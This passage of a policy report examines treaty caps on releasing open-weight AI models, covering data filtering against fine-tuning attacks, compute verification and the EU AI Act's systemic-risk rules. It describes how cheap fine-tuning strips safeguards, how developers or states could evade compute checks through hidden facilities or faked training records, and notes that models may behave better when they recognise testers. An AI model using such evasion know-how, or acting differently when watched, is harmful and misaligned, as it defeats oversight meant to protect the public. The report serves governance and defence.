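The stages vary widely in length. Commey counts 264 days between OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 in 2019 and the release of the largest version's weights. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights eleven days after it opened hosted access.

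Casper and colleagues also consider technical options between open and closed release, but none looks ready. A developer could publish most of a model and keep the rest on its own servers, but attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden part of a small model. Encryption that lets users run a model without seeing its weights is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times fewer than today's large ones. For now, staged release mostly means an API or private copies for approved users. Neither counts as publication under the two model clauses proposed earlier, so a release cap would block only the last stage, when the developer publishes the weights.

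A defender-first release gives selected defenders the model before the public. To gain an exclusive head start, they have to put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights come out. Commey gives the chance that a typical defender manages this:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ is the rate at which adversaries find substitutes, and τ is the length of the head start in years. Commey's illustrative μ is 2.5, so defenders take about five months on average. With that value and his λ of 0.95, the chance is 7% for eleven days, 60% for six months and 66% for 264 days. It never exceeds 72%, however long the public waits.

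If defenders are slow and adversaries fast, a long window achieves little. With μ at 0.5 and λ at 4, a one-year window gives an 11% chance, and a longer one adds almost nothing. Commey therefore recommends tying the window to milestones such as tested patches and protected systems, not just to a date. His formula leaves out the chance that one of the selected defenders leaks the model, which would grow with the size of the group.

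Commey's wider comparison, which favoured a window of 1.72 years, depends heavily on irreversibility. He gives immediate open release a one-off penalty of 0.38 because nobody can recall the weights. Without that penalty, immediate release with safeguards scores better than the 1.72-year window (about −0.73 versus −0.86). In his analysis, waiting also provides no information about whether the AI model is dangerous. It helps by giving defenders time and by postponing losses, which count for less the later they occur. A good test during the window would strengthen the case for waiting.

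### A margin for the capability cap, a low start for the compute cap

People can keep improving a published model's weights for years after it is tested. Tse and colleagues recommend testing again whenever a developer materially changes a model's training, tools or form of release. A bad result can lead to new restrictions on a hosted model, but they accept that for a published model the response has to come from elsewhere, such as sites that host the weights and better defences.

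A capability cap therefore needs a safety margin, so that a model scores well below the dangerous level on the day of the test. A simple version of the rule is:

pass mark = C − g × H

C is the score at which a model becomes dangerous, g is the number of points that better tools add each year to the score of the same weights, and H is the number of years the weights are likely to matter. Suppose C is 60 points out of 100, tools add 8 points a year, and people will use the model for three years. The limit at release is then 60 − (8 × 3) = 36. A model that scored 45 would look safe at release but exceed 60 within two years.

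This margin allows for tools invented after the release, which testers can't use however thoroughly they fine-tune the model. It is separate from the lower line for open weights discussed earlier, which allows for the wider range of attackers and the lack of monitoring. The margin could also be too large, because defences may improve along with the tools, and Tse and colleagues make the acceptable level depend partly on how much harm a society can absorb.

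Nobody has measured g well enough to put it in a treaty. Casper and colleagues write that this hidden room for improvement is poorly understood for open-weight models. H is also uncertain, and a treaty could make it longer. Today, better models usually replace a published model quickly. If a training cap stops progress, an old model may stay among the best available for a decade, giving attackers more reason to keep improving it.

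Lowering a compute cap also affects only future models. Suppose the parties set it at 10^25 FLOP and decide a year later that 10^24 would have been safer. They can block new releases above 10^24, but the models already released stay public. If they had started at 10^24 and found it too strict, they could have raised it, and users would have received the withheld models a year late. It's therefore better to start low and raise the cap as evidence comes in. Scher and colleagues also favour a cautious threshold because of the harm that setting it too high could do.

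Developers who expect the cap to fall will want to release their models before it does. A cut announced six months ahead could cause a rush of releases just above the new cap, so the parties would probably have to apply cuts as soon as they announce them. A temporary cut also gives weak protection, because a developer could release a model during even a short gap before the next restriction.

### Safeguards meant to survive modification

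A developer could reduce the need for caution by building safeguards that last, but ordinary safeguards do not. Developers usually add them after the main training. Casper and colleagues report that outside testers have consistently undone them, including those designed to resist such changes, with at most a few hundred steps of further training, each a small adjustment of the weights.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from learning dangerous material by filtering their training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. One model was trained on unfiltered text, and the others on text from which the researchers had removed documents related to biological threats. A list of warning terms was used to flag documents, and a small language model then selected which of those to remove. A stricter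 version of the filter removed every flagged document, which came to 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. Running the small model took less than 1% of the training compute.

The researchers then attacked the models by training them for another 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biology papers related to such threats. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added afterwards. Harmless further training quickly undid those other safeguards but didn't weaken the filter's effect. On unrelated subjects, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one.

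The results have important limits. The tests used factual knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge and did not measure the ability to make a weapon. A filtered model could still answer questions when the researchers supplied a document containing the answer. Another safeguard helped prevent this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false information about biological threats, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

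The small scale of the tests is another reason for caution. By the 6ND formula, each model took about 2.3×10^22 FLOP to train, less than a hundredth of the compute used to train Kimi K2. The attack took about 1.3×10^19 FLOP, 0.06% of the original training. Resisting 10,000 steps is a large advance on resisting a few hundred, but running that many may still be cheap for an attacker. Casper and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, say that such attacks may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They add that it's unclear how hard it would be for attackers to obtain suitable training data.

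Filtering has also worked unevenly. Casper and colleagues describe the version OpenAI used for gpt-oss as ineffective, and say comparisons are difficult because companies publish few details. They think filtering works best for whole fields of science and are unsure whether it can separate offensive hacking from defensive security, which draw on much of the same knowledge. This is a problem for a treaty because tests are most advanced for cyberattacks, where filtering is least promising.

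Later research has tried to make filtering more precise and more durable. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) addresses the loss of good text when a harmless document is removed because it may contain a few unwanted words. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with training that suppresses a model's knowledge of a subject. At one billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as with filtering alone to bring the model to an unfiltered model's level. Their test subject was medical knowledge, which most developers would want to keep, and the model was smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*.

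Some evidence suggests that filtering works better as models grow. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which filtering reduced unwanted knowledge more in larger models, up to 1.8 billion parameters. Extrapolating from models this small to one with a trillion parameters would be a guess. The developers of two biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, already leave out data on certain viruses, but nobody had established how well this resists further training.

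A capability cap can give developers a reason to filter training data, because they may publish a filtered model if it still scores below the limit after testers fine-tune it. A compute cap doesn't provide this incentive, because filtered and unfiltered models of the same size have nearly the same training compute.

### Weights that are already public

A treaty can't make existing models private again. Scher and colleagues accept this and would limit further training on them to 10^23 FLOP. That is about 2% of the original training compute of gpt-oss-120B, but a generous allowance for fine-tuning. All of DeepSeek-V3's post-training took about 6×10^21 FLOP, and the attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 1.2×10^19. So the limit could stop someone from building a much stronger model on top of an old one, but not from removing the old model's safeguards or teaching it a dangerous speciality. Sixteen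 H100s, the largest group that their draft leaves unmonitored, would take about seven months to reach the limit at the efficiency of DeepSeek-V3's main training run.

Drafters of a release cap also have to decide whether copying an old model counts as publishing it. The compute clause proposed earlier, read literally, would make hosting sites delete every model above T, including ones that had been public for years. This would inconvenience ordinary users, while attackers could keep their copies. Drafters could exempt unmodified copies of models published before a fixed date and still let the technical body order the removal of an especially dangerous one. The date should be early in the negotiations, or developers will have time to publish whatever they expect the treaty to forbid.

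The hardest case is a public model that proves catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues argue that controls must then cover inference (running the model) as well as training. They want to stop training early partly because controls on inference would be more invasive. For open weights, such controls could mean checking what people do on their own machines.

Their rules on chips would already provide some of that control. Anyone running Kimi K3 on the recommended 64 chips would almost certainly exceed the sixteen-H100 limit and have to use a monitored facility, where inspectors could look for forbidden models. But gpt-oss-120b runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, so the limit would not cover it. The public models that a treaty could still control are therefore mostly the largest ones, and that control would weaken as people learned to run them on fewer chips.

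## Verifying compliance with each kind of cap

A breach of a release cap is easier to notice than a breach of a training cap, because a state can hide a training run, but inspectors can download any model it releases to the public. By the time inspectors notice a breach, however, other people already have copies that nobody can recall. The uploader may be anonymous, and the file contains no reliable record of how the model was trained. A treaty body therefore has to check models before release and be able to investigate files that appear without approval.

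### What inspectors can learn from a published file

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* why examining a company's public products is usually a poor way to verify rules on AI. The company may have other systems that it keeps private. It may recognise a tester's requests and behave better in response. The rule may also concern how the company trained the model, which testers can't determine from the model's answers. The first two problems matter much less when the weights are public, because publication is itself the breach and testers can run the model on their own machines. But the training history stays hidden, which is a serious problem for a compute cap.

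Inspectors can count the parameters in the file, and the code needed to run it shows how many are active for each token. That gives them N in the formula for training compute, C = 6ND, but the file doesn't contain D, the number of training tokens. Training LLM-jp-4 8B on 21 trillion tokens instead of 10.5 trillion would have doubled its compute to 1.1×10^24 FLOP, above a cap of 10^24, without changing the file's size or layout. The model would probably have performed better, but better data could have had the same effect.

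The parameter count is better evidence of training compute for very large models. Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would pass 10^24 FLOP after 1.6 trillion tokens, about a tenth of what Moonshot used for Kimi K2. A developer would have little reason to train such a large model on so little data. Drafters could therefore presume that any model above a certain size breaks the cap unless its developer proves otherwise. That presumption would not help with small models, including distilled ones, because the file does not show how much compute went into the teacher model.

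Under a capability cap, a state can test an unapproved model file and could show the other parties that the model exceeds the agreed level, without ever learning who made it or how.

### Checking a declared training run

To verify a compute total, inspectors need records from the time of training. Scher and colleagues propose starting with a register of chips. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each state would move every cluster with more computing capacity than sixteen H100s into declared facilities. It would give the technical body the chips' locations, the number of each type, how they are connected and, where possible, their serial numbers. States would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body certified their destruction.

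Inspectors visiting a facility to approve a run could not take away data or storage devices, and the technical body's staff could examine the training code and data only under supervision.

Someone then has to check that the declared run produced the weights. Baker and colleagues describe a method in which inspectors re-run random parts of the training on chips they trust and see whether they get approximately the same results. The developer has to save copies of the model at intervals during training and keep the data used between them.

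If a developer has falsified 50 of the 1,000 equal stretches of training in its record, inspectors who re-run 60 stretches at random have about a 95% chance of picking at least one false one. This uses 6% of the original compute, which for a model like DeepSeek-V3 would take 1,000 H100s about a week at the efficiency of DeepSeek's own run. The calculation assumes that re-running a false stretch always exposes it. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to fake a record that passes, and they list tests for such fakes among the unsolved research problems.

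This method suits a release cap better than a training cap. A genuine record that runs from random starting values to the published weights accounts for all the training of those weights. Inspectors don't need to know what the developer's other chips were used for, except to rule out a fake record or an undeclared teacher model. Under a training cap, they have to account for those chips too, because a secret run breaks the rule even if nobody publishes the result.

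Baker and colleagues suggest accounting for a whole facility's computation by measuring its power use or sampling the data that passes between chips, then comparing the results with the declared work. Power measurements have a margin of error, which matters a great deal at low thresholds. A facility with 10,000 H100s running at 35% of their rated speed performs about 1.1×10^26 FLOP in a year. If 1% of that is unaccounted for, it is enough to train a model with 10^24 FLOP.

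Baker and colleagues also designed their methods for larger projects, which they define as thousands of chips working for several months. Even 2,000 H100s, running at 35% of their rated speed for two months, would perform 3.6×10^24 FLOP. A cap at 10^24 FLOP is therefore below the scale of these projects, and a cap at 10^27 is far above it.

At first, people may be a better source of evidence than sensors. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need no new technology, and large training projects involve many people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Meta named 529 for Llama 3. But a state could run a secret project with a small, carefully watched team, and the team could be even smaller if AI systems did more of the engineering.

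### Finding chips that nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the control of AI chips into three problems: stopping monitored facilities from breaking the rules, making sure that new chips go to monitored facilities, and finding hidden chips. They expect states to be able to keep monitored facilities compliant, since inspectors can cut the power as a last resort. They are similarly optimistic about new chips because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that the most advanced factories use.

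Hidden chips are the hardest problem. Epoch AI has located facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for large, visible sites, so a wider search would find more. It also traced 15.7 million chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them, though knowing the owner doesn't always reveal the location. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

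Satellites can reliably find facilities that use more than about 10 megawatts (MW), enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The main clue is cooling equipment that is unusually large for the size of the building. The 10 MW figure comes from a single analysis, in which an automated classifier recognised every data centre above that level in its sample and missed all four below it. Four is a very small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the figure applies only to facilities that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state might be able to conceal one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

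A facility at the satellite limit could pass a low compute cap quickly. Scher and colleagues assume that sixteen H100s take a week to perform 10^22 FLOP. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a day. This requires the chips to run at almost their full rated speed, so the next table uses 35% of rated speed instead, as in DeepSeek-V3's training. The table's descriptions follow Koopmanschap and Barten.

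| H100s | Power | What an observer would see | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary cooling units | 11 months | 9 years | over 900 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | 1 month | 11 months | over 90 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | 3 days | 1 month | 9 years |
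| 100,000 | 100 MW | A site that is difficult to conceal | 8 hours | 3 days | 11 months |

A facility that satellites would probably miss could therefore exceed a cap of 10^24 in a month and a cap of 10^25 within a year. Exceeding 10^27 within a year would take a site that is hard to hide. Negotiators need to lower a compute cap as algorithms improve, but every tenfold cut means that inspectors have to find sites a tenth of the size.

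Lowering the power threshold also increases the number of sites to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that there are between 335 and 1,325 data centres of all kinds above 10 MW worldwide. That is comparable to the number of nuclear facilities the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors, which is more than 700. Above 0.1 MW there are between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres, and millions of other businesses use a similar amount of power.

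Dividing a training run among several sites would make the search even harder. Researchers disagree about how much this reduces efficiency, but cautious treaty drafters would assume that distributed training can work.

These limits are less damaging to a release cap than to a training cap. Training a model in a hidden facility doesn't breach a release cap until someone publishes the model. The parties then have the model and can ask its developer for a training record. If the treaty made publishing without a valid record a violation in itself, a developer who couldn't produce one would be in breach even if no one ever found the facility. The compute clause proposed earlier does not include this rule.

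### Testing a model before its release

Under a capability cap, the treaty's testers need the weights before release, because they have to fine-tune the model as an attacker might. A developer would normally hesitate to show its weights to testers from a rival state, but it gives up less if it plans to publish them anyway. If the model fails, however, the testers have a model that is too dangerous to publish under the treaty, along with a version they have fine-tuned to be even more dangerous.

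The tests also need protection. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that a test of knowledge about biological weapons may contain such knowledge. A developer who knows the questions can also train a model to pass them without making it safe. The test therefore has to run without the developer seeing the questions or the tester seeing the model's weights.

Confidential computing, a security feature of some recent AI chips, can do this in principle. The developer supplies encrypted weights, the testers supply encrypted questions, and the chip runs only a program both sides have inspected. Both receive the result with a digital signature showing which program produced it. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated such an arrangement with private data from more than one organisation.

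Harack thinks the AI industry could use the same approach at scale now for commercial models, but he would not trust it to keep secrets from the United States or China if either made a serious effort to break it. Baker and colleagues have similar doubts. They cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security features.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a data centre that both sides have checked, to keep rivals' secrets safe from each other. Baker and colleagues describe how the two sides could share control of such a data centre. The testers' side would provide and guard the computers to prevent tampering with the test. The developer's side would control everything that left the building, and might block radio signals, so that only the agreed results got out.

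Worst-case testing is hard to fit into this arrangement. Both sides can inspect a fixed program in advance, but to bring out a model's full abilities, testers need to look at early results, change their methods and try again. Human testers who did this would learn secrets they couldn't unlearn. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI agents might eventually do the work, since operators could erase the agents' memories afterwards, but it is unclear when such agents will be reliable enough. Until then, a treaty body would probably have to use people for the most capable models and accept that some information would leak.

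American and Chinese teams could each test the same weights with their own secret methods. Suppose each team objects to 80% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones, and their mistakes are independent. If either team can block a release, they block 96% of dangerous models but also almost 10% of safe ones. If both must object to block a release, they block only 0.25% of safe models but miss 36% of dangerous ones. The teams would probably share some blind spots, so the second test would add less than it does in this example.

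Letting either team block a release seems right when nobody can undo a mistake, but a state could use this power to hold back a competitor's products. The treaty could require a team that objects to repeat its result in front of the other side. A team that has made the model do something dangerous should be able to do it again, but it would have to reveal some of its methods and might prefer not to object. Testing institutes in allied countries already work together, as the American and British ones did on Kimi K3, but joint testing by rivals would be much harder to arrange.

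### Matching the released file to the tested one

A developer could submit one model for testing and publish another. To prevent this, the technical body can use a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the contents of a file. Changing even one weight changes the code, and nobody can practically make a different file with the same code. The technical body would calculate the fingerprint before the testers altered the model and list it when the model passed. Anyone who downloaded the published file could then calculate its code and compare it with the listed one.

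Software distributors already use fingerprints to show that a download is genuine. Their use in an AI treaty is only a proposal. Harack and colleagues include model fingerprints and a model registry among possible verification tools. The same registry would work for a compute cap. Inspectors would check that the final copy of the model in the training record has the same fingerprint as the published file, so that a developer couldn't present the record of a smaller run.

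Requiring an exact match can be too strict. People often round a model's weights to fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware, which changes the fingerprint but leaves the model much the same. The technical body could make the common rounded versions itself and list their fingerprints too, but it couldn't do this for the thousands of fine-tuned versions that other people make. A file whose fingerprint isn't listed may be safe, but nobody has checked it, so drafters would need a separate rule for modified models.

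### What exists already

Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computations, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues also think the technical methods could be evaded until researchers make much more progress. The two reports are not fully independent, since Miles Brundage co-wrote both, and neither team could examine a working verification system because nobody has built one.

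| Step | Used for | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register and inspections | Compute cap | Proposed for AI; arms-control treaties provide models |
| Tracking new chips from the factory | Compute cap | Proposed; the small number of manufacturers would help |
| Re-running samples of training | Compute cap | Researchers have methods but can't yet rule out fakes |
| Power sensors and readers for chip traffic | Compute cap | Engineers still have to develop and test them for this use |
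| Confidential testing | Capability cap | Demonstrated with a company; too weak against major powers |
| Jointly controlled data centre | Both | Proposed |
| File fingerprints | Both | In common use for software; proposed for a treaty |
| Whistleblower programmes | Both | Ready to set up; nobody knows how well they would work |

A release cap could start before all of this was ready. States could begin with declarations, whistleblower programmes and fingerprints, and rely on confidential computing for models whose developers don't fear spying by a major power. These measures would catch careless developers and probably many dishonest ones, but not a determined state.

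### Timing, intrusion and disputes

To show that it complied with a compute cap, a developer has to keep records from the first day of training. A firm that decides only later to publish may not have saved the intermediate copies of the model that inspectors need, and it can't recreate them without repeating much of the run. For a capability cap, testers can start with any finished model, even if its developer kept no records. However, testing delays the release, while a firm with a complete training record might get approval under a compute cap within days.

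How much each cap intrudes on states and firms depends on whether the treaty also limits training. The draft by Scher and colleagues calls for monitoring whole data centres to enforce limits on training. This monitoring would cover facilities that never publish anything, and Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will also use AI for secret work. A compute cap on release alone could leave those facilities out and apply only to developers who wanted to publish. Those developers would have to show inspectors their training data and code, which they may value more than the weights. A capability cap would let them keep their data and code private, but they would have to let outsiders make their model as dangerous as possible.

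Disputes over a compute cap should usually be narrower than disputes over a capability cap. If the cap is 10^25 FLOP, DeepSeek-V3 is below it by a factor of three, so a 10% error in the count would not change whether it complies. Serious disputes would mainly concern models close to the cap and records that might be fake. Under a capability cap, parties can dispute any passing result, because tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe.

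It is easier to prove that a published model exceeds a capability cap than a compute cap, because the accuser can test the released weights and invite others to repeat the test. Under a compute cap, the accuser usually needs records that only the developer has.

### Thefts, leaks and states outside the treaty

A thief or an employee might publish a model that its developer meant to keep private. The clauses proposed earlier forbid a state from publishing such a model or permitting others to, but they do not specify whether a state that guarded the weights badly has "permitted" the leak. A government could also arrange a release and claim that the weights were stolen.

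Baker and colleagues suggest using prompt reporting to decide who is to blame for violations in general. A company or its government will usually notice a problem before foreign inspectors do. If it reports the problem quickly, the other parties have some reason to believe it, but if it stays silent, they can suspect it was involved. Fingerprints could also help. If developers and the joint project gave the technical body fingerprints of their unreleased models, it could identify an unaltered copy as soon as it appeared online. To identify an altered copy, experts would have to compare the weights directly, perhaps in the jointly controlled data centre.

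Neither release cap limits the models available to steal, because developers and a joint project may keep models they can't publish. A training cap does limit them, although its exemptions may leave a few very attractive targets. A release cap would therefore need security rules for unreleased weights. Baker and colleagues don't cover the general cybersecurity of AI companies, so drafters would have to look elsewhere for a way to verify these rules.

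States outside the treaty can publish whatever they like. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea did so after leaving. The comparison is only partial, because each state keeps control of its own bombs, whereas people everywhere can use a dangerous model if a single state outside an AI treaty publishes it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China halted AI development but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

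Some places outside an AI treaty may still cooperate. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts nuclear inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI, which would bring TSMC's factories under inspection.

If an uncooperative state published a model, the parties could test it and tell hosting sites in their own countries to remove it, but copies elsewhere would remain. They would have a better chance of preventing the release by stopping that state from acquiring large numbers of chips. Scher and colleagues would ban exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to states that stay outside. The parties would need to track chips to enforce that ban, even if they had chosen a capability cap.

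## How the EU AI Act treats open-source models with systemic risk

The European Union already applies a compute threshold to open-weight models, though nobody has yet tried to enforce a treaty cap on them. The EU's AI Act classifies the most capable general-purpose AI models as models "with systemic risk" and gives their developers extra duties, whether or not they publish the weights. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces those duties through its AI Office.

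The Act's treatment of models above the threshold is closest to the duty to test described in the first section. It does not ban their publication, although the Commission can restrict or recall individual models.

Only a general-purpose model can be classed as having systemic risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out a rule of thumb that a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. This threshold is roughly the compute needed to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data, so even the small Japanese models discussed earlier qualify as general-purpose.

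A narrow model does not count as general-purpose, however much compute it used. The guidelines give two examples, a model that can only transcribe speech and one that only models the weather, each trained with 10^24 FLOP. By the same reasoning, a model trained only on genetic sequences would probably fall outside the systemic-risk rules, even if it could help someone design a pathogen. A treaty that copied the EU's definition would have the same gap.

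### How a model enters the class

The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the law as of 27 July 2026. A model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The legal test is capability, but the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Kimi K3 is probably above this threshold, while DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120B are below it.

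The European Commission's *Article 52* page says a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or of learning that it will. The requirement to notify in advance matters for open weights because a model might cross 10^25 FLOP near the end of training, and its developer could then finish and publish it within two weeks. The law firm Pinsent Masons points to a recital, an explanatory paragraph preceding the Act's articles. According to the recital, developers allocate compute well in advance, so they should know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold. The Commission therefore gets early warning, but the developer doesn't have to wait for its approval.

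A developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model, "exceptionally", presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The burden of proof is on the developer, and the model stays in the class if the arguments are too weak. Proving the absence of systemic risk could be difficult because the risks are so varied. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. A developer that had filtered biological material out of the training data would still have to address the other risks.

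The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk, using criteria in the Act's Annex XIII. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Designation could cover a dangerous distilled model whose own training used little compute. The developer may ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Designation works better for hosted models than for open ones, because an open model's weights may already be public when the Commission notices what the model can do.

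The Commission must amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the 10^25 threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July without changing that threshold.

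If the threshold changes, it may well rise, whereas a release cap would need to fall as algorithms improve. The European Commission says the threshold is meant to capture models that match or exceed the most advanced ones so far, and that the class may change as technology advances and society adapts. As ordinary models pass 10^25, a class meant for the frontier needs a higher threshold. If the EU raised it to 10^26, Kimi K3 would probably leave the class unless the Commission designated it, even though its weights would be no safer.

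### Which duties apply to an open model

The Act imposes duties on a model's "provider", usually its developer, once the provider places the model on the EU market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this happens when a company first supplies the model there in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge. Uploading weights for anyone to download can therefore count, even if the company charges nothing.

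The next table combines Article 52 with the duties in Articles 53, 54 and 55, assuming that the model's licence qualifies as open source. The source for Article 53 is the European Commission's *Article 53* page. The source for Articles 54 and 55 is artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act, including its *Article 55* page.

| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Open-source model with systemic risk |
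|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities, Article 53(1)(a) | No | Yes |
| Give information to firms that build on the model, Article 53(1)(b) | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law, Article 53(1)(c) | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content, Article 53(1)(d) | Yes | Yes |
| Cooperate with the authorities, Article 53(3) | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based outside the EU, Article 54 | No | Yes |
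| Notify the Commission, Article 52 | No | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, including adversarial testing, Article 55(1)(a) | No | Yes |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks, Article 55(1)(b) | No | Yes |
| Track and report serious incidents, Article 55(1)(c) | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack, Article 55(1)(d) | No | Yes |

The exemptions for open-source models, in Articles 53(2) and 54(6), do not apply to models with systemic risk. Recital 104, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that openness justifies exceptions to transparency rules, but that an open licence is not "a sufficient reason" to excuse the developer of a systemic-risk model from its obligations. Publishing a model's weights and architecture shows other firms a good deal about how it works, but doesn't make it less able to help with a cyberattack.

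The representative gives the authorities a contact inside the EU when the developer is based elsewhere, such as in China or the United States. The representative must check that the technical documentation exists and keep a copy for ten years after the model reaches the market. A representative who has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules must resign and tell the AI Office why.

Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that Meta refused. A developer who doesn't follow the code has the same legal duties and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

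### Which licences count as open source

To qualify for the open-source exemption in Article 53(2), a model must have a licence that allows people to access, use, modify and distribute it. An open-weight model can therefore fail to qualify because of its licence. The developer must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and how to use it, but does not have to publish the training data or code.

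A non-commercial clause disqualifies a model because it denies every business one of the required freedoms, the freedom to use the model. PPC Land's summary of the guidelines states that the licence must grant the freedoms without commercial restrictions. A limit on users should also disqualify a model. For example, a licence that requires any company with more than 100 million users to ask for separate permission doesn't grant those companies the freedom to use the model.

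Recital 102 of the Act, as reproduced by the German data protection consultancy DATUREX, allows an open-source licence to require users to credit the original developer and to keep the same or comparable terms if they redistribute the model.

The developer must not make money from access either. Offering a model free to researchers while charging businesses for a commercial licence counts as monetisation. So does collecting personal data from people who download it, unless the developer uses the data only for security and gains nothing commercially. That exception may let a developer check who downloads a sensitive model. Putting the files on an open repository does not in itself count as monetisation.

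If a licence fails these tests, the developer can still legally publish the model but loses the exemptions. For a model below the systemic-risk threshold, the developer then has to prepare the two sets of documentation and, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative. For a model above the threshold, the duties in the table are the same whatever the licence.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

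Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, so the Act needs a test for when someone who does so becomes responsible for the result. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that, under the Commission's test, someone who modifies a model normally becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 3×10^25 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^25 FLOP.

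Developers who modify someone else's model often don't know how much compute was used to train it. In that case, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3×10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3×10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) adds that the one-third test applies only to other people's modifications ("GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI). Any further training by the original developer counts as work on the same model.

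According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, anyone who modifies a model and becomes a provider usually has to document only their own changes, including the data they added. But if the original model has systemic risk, they take on all the systemic-risk duties, including notification.

The one-third test makes sense for a company worried about accidentally taking on a large developer's legal burden, but it does very little about the misuse of open weights. The fallback of 3.3×10^24 FLOP is about as much compute as DeepSeek used for V3's main training. The biology fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* would need about 1.9×10^20 FLOP on a model with as many active parameters as Kimi K3, less than a ten-thousandth of the fallback. Someone could fine-tune a model this way and upload the result without becoming a provider under the Act, though other laws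 might still apply.

A treaty could use a similar test to decide who must keep records, but it would need a much lower fraction to control what people publish. Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of existing models is 33 times lower than the EU's fallback threshold, but would still allow ordinary fine-tuning.

### Which duties a developer can still meet after publication

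After publishing a model's weights, a developer can still update its documentation, keep a copyright policy and correct its training summary, because these tasks don't require control over other people's copies of the model. The duties in Article 55 are harder to apply to published weights.

Developers can keep testing an open-weight model after release as attack methods improve. But Article 55 requires testing "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks", and most ways to mitigate those risks, such as filtering the training data or giving defenders early access, are available only before release. The duty to assess and mitigate covers risks from a model's development as well as its use, so waiting until publication to begin the assessment is probably too late.

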